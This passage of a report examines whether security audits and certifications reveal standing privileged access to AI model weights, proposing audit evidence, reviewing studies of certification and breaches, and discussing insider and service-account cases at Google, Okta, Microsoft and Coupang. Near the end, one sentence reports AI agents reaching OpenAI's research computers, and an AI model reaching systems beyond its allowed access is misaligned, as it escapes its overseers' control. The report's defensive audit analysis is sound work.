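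They do little about permanent access, though, because they hold auditors to the existing standards. If one of the twelve engineers later stole a model, the accountant could produce records showing that the audit was sound, and peer reviewers would agree.

Brundage and colleagues want to better protect the independence of audits of advanced AI. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and jobs at the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. These proposals would make it easier for an auditor to deliver bad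 news, but the auditor would still need a reason to look for permanent access.

Confidentiality makes poor work harder to spot. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that you can compare any five reports from some firms and find them identical except for the client's logo. A peer reviewer can make that comparison, but a customer usually sees only one report and the public sees none. The PCI Security Standards Council likewise treats the full PCI DSS report on compliance as potentially sensitive, though it expects service providers to share the much shorter attestation with customers. The attestation shows that the company passed, but the tests and samples behind that result are in the full report, which the customer may not get.

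An experienced IT auditor could do most of the checking but might not know to ask about files such as training checkpoints or a compressed copy in a researcher's test folder. Brundage and colleagues think few organisations will have all the necessary expertise in AI, security and governance, and suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

### Evidence that would reveal standing access

An auditor trying to find out who can copy the weights at any given moment would ask for different evidence, most of which already exists in the company's systems.

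| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Effective permissions on every copy of the weights | Combine each account's direct rights with those it gets through groups and roles | People who can read a copy although they aren't on the official list |
| Logs of temporary elevation, with start and end times | Measure how long each grant lasted and look for back-to-back renewals | Temporary access that is permanent in practice |
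| Rights of those who administer the identity system | List everyone who can change groups, approve requests or alter time limits | People who can give themselves access |
| Credentials of service accounts | Find out who can read or reset each one and when it expires | Engineers who can borrow a server's permanent access |
| An attempted read without approval | Have an engineer try to open a file outside her access window | Whether the system really refuses |

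The permissions are the most important item, because a right that nobody has used does not appear in any activity log. An account's "effective" permissions are what it can do under all the rules that apply to it combined. The engineer might have no direct right to a folder but belong to a group that belongs to another group that can read it. For the company with 38 copies of its weights, checking 400 accounts against each copy means 15,200 combinations, which is too many to check by hand, but software can check them all rather than a sample.

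Logs are most useful when the auditor compares two of them. If twelve engineers each elevate their access twice a month, the elevation log should contain 288 entries a year, none longer than four hours. Even a log that fits this pattern would not show a permanent right granted directly on the storage system. The storage system separately logs who read which file. If that log shows that an engineer opened a model at 2:10 a.m. and the elevation log has no window for her at that time, she has access that doesn't go through the elevation process.

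A company can also remove excess permissions just before the auditor arrives. The auditor can check for this by choosing several dates from the past year, without announcing them, and asking for the permissions as they stood on each. This works only if the company keeps a history of its permissions that administrators can't edit.

The attempted read is the simplest test and probably makes companies the most nervous. To avoid putting a model at risk, the company can place a harmless file beside the weights, give it the same permissions, and ask an engineer to open it outside any approved access window. If the file opens, the company has standing access regardless of its policy. If the system refuses, one account can't get in by one route, which is good evidence about the time limit but not about a backup program or a second copy. The auditor can also check whether the attempt set off an alert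 and how long someone took to respond.

None of this evidence obliges an auditor to fail the company. It gives customers, boards or regulators a number they can accept or reject, such as "twelve people and three service accounts can read a full copy at any time". A company has good reason to collect the same evidence before the auditor does.

### Guidelines written for model developers

Some auditors now have instructions that explicitly mention model training. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released in June 2026, are for auditing companies that develop and train AI models. If the company has a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, the auditor obtains it and confirms that the audit's scope included the training environments, the data pipelines and the infrastructure that deploys models. This check addresses the gap left by audits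 of products, since a company would have to disclose that its training clusters were out of scope.

The guidelines are also good on completeness. To test whether a company builds its models securely, the auditor gets an inventory of every model the company developed or modified during the period and compares it with the logs of training jobs and the systems that deploy models. If the logs contain a ninety-day training run that matches nothing in the inventory, the auditor has found a model that the company left out. The PCI DSS tests for 7.2.4 have no similar step to find accounts missing from the list, although the Council's general sampling rule requires a complete population.

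Under the guidelines, auditors also look at how the company handles passwords and keys in its deployment systems, including logs of who used them, and whether it can detect unusual access. They verify that the company signs its weights and checkpoints and checks them before use. A digital signature lets the company detect changes to a file, which protects users from a tampered model. Signatures don't help detect theft, because copying a file leaves its signature intact.

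An auditor could fairly easily combine these steps with the evidence in the table by taking the verified inventory of models and asking for the effective permissions on every copy of each one. Under the guidelines, auditors select a representative sample of models when they inspect development records, which makes sense for a company with hundreds of small models. Sampling would be a mistake when checking access to weights, because a developer usually has only a few models that a thief would most want, and the auditor can check every copy of those.

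## Whether certified companies suffer less misuse of privileged access

The gaps in these audits would matter less if companies that passed them had fewer administrators stealing files, or lost fewer administrator accounts to outsiders. There is very little evidence on whether they do. Researchers have compared companies by their security controls, the state of their networks and their share prices, and insurers have compared them by their claims. None of this work compares misuse of privileged access at certified and uncertified companies.

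Mitch and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied American security regimes, including PCI DSS but not ISO 27001 or SOC 2. They found too little public data on how well the covered organisations protect themselves to draw firm conclusions about which approaches give the best security. Their "high" to "low" ratings of the options for AI are therefore predictions based on each regime's powers and incentives.

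### What researchers have measured

Øyvind Toftegaard, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), studied how ISO 27001 certification affected the technical security of Norway's electricity grid operators. According to his NTNU staff page, *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*, the predicted effect was positive for small operators, inconclusive for medium-sized ones and negative for large ones. Small operators may have had few security routines before they sought a certificate, while large ones may have gained mostly paperwork, but this is a guess. Because he measured technical security and not breaches, even the positive result doesn't show that fewer attacks succeeded.

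In his doctoral thesis, Toftegaard concluded that regulators should combine managerial requirements with technical ones. ISO 27001 is mostly managerial and leaves technical requirements like a time limit on administrator rights to the company.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the best study of security and later attacks, but it compares firms by their controls instead of their certificates. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021 that asked firms which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past year.

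Firms with more security measures reported more attacks, but many firms buy security after an attack, so this doesn't show that the measures failed. The researchers therefore needed something that had led some firms to adopt more measures before the year in question. They used a June 2017 government security directive and studied the 993 firms that knew about it.

The 384 firms that said they had fully implemented the directive used 15.8 measures on average, and 42% of them had handled an attack. The other 609 used 14.7 measures, and 49% had handled one. Dividing the 7-point difference by the 1.1 extra measures gives a crude estimate that the share of firms handling an attack falls by 6 percentage points for each extra measure. The researchers' full model also adjusts for things that make a firm a tempting target, such as size and cloud use. It predicts that a large, high-revenue firm that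 uses the cloud would reduce its chance of an incident from 81% to 58% by adopting 18 measures instead of 13.

This method works only if the directive affected attacks through the 20 measures alone. Firms that implemented a government document of more than 140 pages were probably more careful in other ways too, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the measures. The survey also relied on firms' own answers and counted attempted attacks along with successful ones. The study is still good evidence that security controls help, but the researchers draw no conclusions about particular measures, so their result doesn't show what temporary elevation would add.

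People often cite a 2015 finding by Verizon's investigators that none of the breached companies they had examined over ten years fully complied with PCI DSS when the breach happened. However, investigators look hard for a broken rule after a theft, and in a standard this long they will usually find one. Some of those companies may have passed an assessment months earlier and would have counted as compliant if nobody had broken in.

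Studies of how share prices react to certification disagree. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports a positive average reaction to 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification, while Gandal and colleagues cite another study that found a negative one. A certificate could raise a company's share price by attracting customers, even if it did not prevent any misuse of access.

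### Insurers' data on administrator rights

In insurance data, privileged access is a separate measure. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American claims data, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the rate of incidents among organisations without the control by the rate among those with it. A score of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to report an incident.

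Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers scored 2.92, the second-highest result. If 2% of organisations with this software reported an incident, about 5.8% of those without it would have. Only 35% of organisations used it. The score is encouraging, but the software covers people's rights over their own desktops and laptops. Limiting those rights makes it harder for malicious software to take over a machine. The engineer could lose every administrator right on her laptop and still read all the files in the weight storage.

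Requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators scored 0.85, meaning organisations with this rule were about 18% more likely to report an incident. Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect, and found a benefit only where organisations also required it for remote logins and for their most sensitive data. The higher incident rate is probably not due to the second login step itself, but to organisations with more to lose adopting it sooner. Differences between organisations can also explain part of the 2.92, because a company that manages administrator rights on every laptop probably does many other things well. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warns that the controls are correlated in practice.

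Two years later, privileged access management was not among the five most effective controls. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) lists the five as secure settings, software that detects attacks on individual computers, logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident response planning. Privileged access management may still have been effective, because the ranking is relative and more organisations had adopted the basic controls by then.

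According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the difference in breach risk now lies in how fully organisations use the controls they have. Marsh McLennan found that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. For privileged access, an insurer could similarly ask what share of a company's administrator rights expires automatically.

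Insurers would have trouble checking whether certified companies suffer less misuse of privileged access. Pain and Romanosky explain in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026) that most insurers can see little of their clients' internal security, and that some clients worry about how sharing information will affect their prices and coverage. Claims are also a poor measure of model weight theft. A company usually notices when ransomware shuts down its business, but it may never notice that an employee copied a model, and even if it notices, it may have no insured loss.

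### How selection distorts the comparison

Certified companies could have fewer breaches even if certification did nothing, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose there are 500 careful companies, of which 5% have a breach each year whether or not they are certified, and 500 careless ones, of which 15% do. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate, the certified group contains 400 careful companies and 100 careless ones. It has 35 breaches a year, a rate of 7%, while the uncertified group has 65, a rate of 13%.

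Other differences make certificates look worse than they are. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, found that large American companies whose business exposed them more to technology were more likely to have one of the AICPA's SOC audits. In a summary of the research, Schoenfeld describes this exposure as managing data for corporate customers. Such companies have good reason to reassure their customers, but they also hold a lot of data that criminals want.

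Companies may also seek a certificate because they have just had a breach, so a comparison of certified and uncertified companies would need the date of each certificate. Gandal and colleagues describe two studies of American hospitals in which timing made a large difference. One found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. The other separated investments made before a breach from those made after it, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a breach later.

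### Four companies that held certificates

Individual cases can at least show how people misuse valid access. According to the indictment in the Google case, Google authorised Ding to see confidential information about the hardware and software behind its AI supercomputers as part of his job. He used that access to copy text into a notes program on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

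Google held ISO 27001 certification for its cloud services at the time, but engineers' internal design documents may well have fallen outside its scope. Temporary elevation would probably have helped very little, because Ding read the documents with an ordinary engineer's access and had about eleven months to copy them. Limits on copying and uploading files would have been more useful, as would an alert when confidential text appeared in a personal account.

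The breach at Okta, which sells login systems to other companies, involved a service account. Okta said that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop and saved the service account's password to that profile. An intruder, who probably got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device, had access to Okta's customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder reached files belonging to 134 customers and used session tokens from some of the files to take over the sessions of five of those customers.

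Okta had ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports, but it described the support system as separate from the login service it sells, so the audits may not have covered that system. Giving Okta's employees elevated access only temporarily wouldn't have stopped someone who had a service account's password. Restricting that account to the computers where its software ran, as the PCI DSS guidance suggests, probably would have stopped them.

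The email breach that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 also depended on access granted to software. Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old test account without multi-factor authentication. They then took over an old test application that still had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes. They read the emails of senior executives and security staff.

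Microsoft held ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports for its cloud services. Those audits cover how Microsoft runs the services for customers, so a test environment it set up for itself may have been out of scope. Temporary access could have prevented much of the damage if Microsoft had applied it to software as well as people, because the application's rights would have expired when the test ended. A quarterly review of service accounts, like the one in the CIS Controls, might also have caught the application, since someone would have had to record its current purpose.

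The South Korean online retailer Coupang held ISMS-P, a national certificate for security and privacy management. Coupang said in December 2025 that a former employee had used a stolen internal security key to reach data from about 33 million customer accounts. If he took the key while he worked there, replacing it when he left would have cancelled it, but limiting his own administrator rights to four hours would not have. According to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*, the South Korean government decided to examine both the management system Coupang had submitted and whether its actual operations met the certificate's standards.

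AI agents reached OpenAI's own research computers in July 2026, so a company has reason to include service accounts when it works out who could misuse its access.

These cases give temporary elevation only limited support. It would have done little to stop Ding, and it would have helped at Okta, Microsoft and Coupang only if the companies had also limited how long passwords, keys and software permissions stayed valid. An AI company that gives its engineers elevated access for four hours at a time but lets its service accounts keep the same passwords for years is still open to much the same attacks.

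### Why a list of breaches can't settle it

Nearly all large technology companies have a certificate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXSI and Mistral all cite ISO 27001 or SOC 2 for at least some of their services. Nearly all large technology companies that suffer a breach will therefore have one too, so the cases above don't show that certificates are ineffective.

The share was lower in Schoenfeld's sample, from around 2019. About 62% of information technology companies in the S&P 500 had a SOC audit, as did 29% of all companies in the index. Those figures include SOC audits other than SOC 2.

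Suppose 95% of large technology companies are certified and 20 have a breach. If certification makes no difference, about 19 of the 20 should be certified. If it halves the risk, about 18 should be. A list of 20 breached companies is too short to distinguish between these two cases.

South Korea's figures have a similar problem. Asia Business Daily reports that 27 of the 263 companies with an ISMS-P certificate, about 10%, had experienced data breaches. Critics object that the authorities had never revoked a certificate despite these breaches. But the 10% figure is weak evidence on whether certification works without the breach rate for similar uncertified companies.

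Officials have made later comparisons harder. Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches* describes a plan to revoke the certificates of companies that seriously break the law, for example by leaking data on over 10 million people. The penalty may be reasonable, but it removes the worst cases from the certified group and makes the remaining companies look safer.

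*No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches*, published by PECB, which sells certification, recommends getting certified because no certified company appeared on a list of large breaches in 2014 and 2015. This is weak evidence because few companies were certified, only about 24,000 worldwide in 2014 by PECB's figures. If 5% of the companies large enough to appear on such a list were certified, and certification had no effect, a list of ten breaches would still include no certified company about 60% of the time.

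### A study that could answer the question

A better study would match companies of similar size, industry and attractiveness to thieves, then compare them by measured standing access. Researchers would collect the effective permissions on each company's most valuable files on random dates and calculate how many account-hours of access people and software had. They would then count cases of misuse over several years. If they also recorded which certificates each company held, they could find out whether certified companies have less standing access, and whether customers can learn anything from a certificate that they couldn't learn from the access figures.

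The study would have to be large, because discovered misuse is rare. If 2% of companies with a lot of standing access discovered a case each year, and halving the risk cut this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. There aren't nearly that many developers of advanced AI, so most of the evidence would have to come from other industries.

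Companies with good logs would also discover more of the misuse that occurs, which could make them look worse than companies that never check. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing every company the same way, for example by giving professional testers one administrator's password and recording whether they can open a harmless file stored beside valuable ones.

A single large company could run a smaller version of this experiment. It could randomly choose half of its storage teams to start using temporary elevation six months before the rest, then send in the testers. Random selection would avoid the bias that arises when careful teams volunteer first. The experiment would measure misuse of stolen passwords better than misuse by dishonest engineers, who can wait for their own access window. The company could have results within a year.

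Insurers may be in the best position to run the larger study, since they already have thousands of clients and records of their claims. Pain and Romanosky want them to collect security data automatically from clients' networks and cloud systems and rely less on questionnaires. If those data included who can read which files and for how long, insurers could compare clients by standing access.
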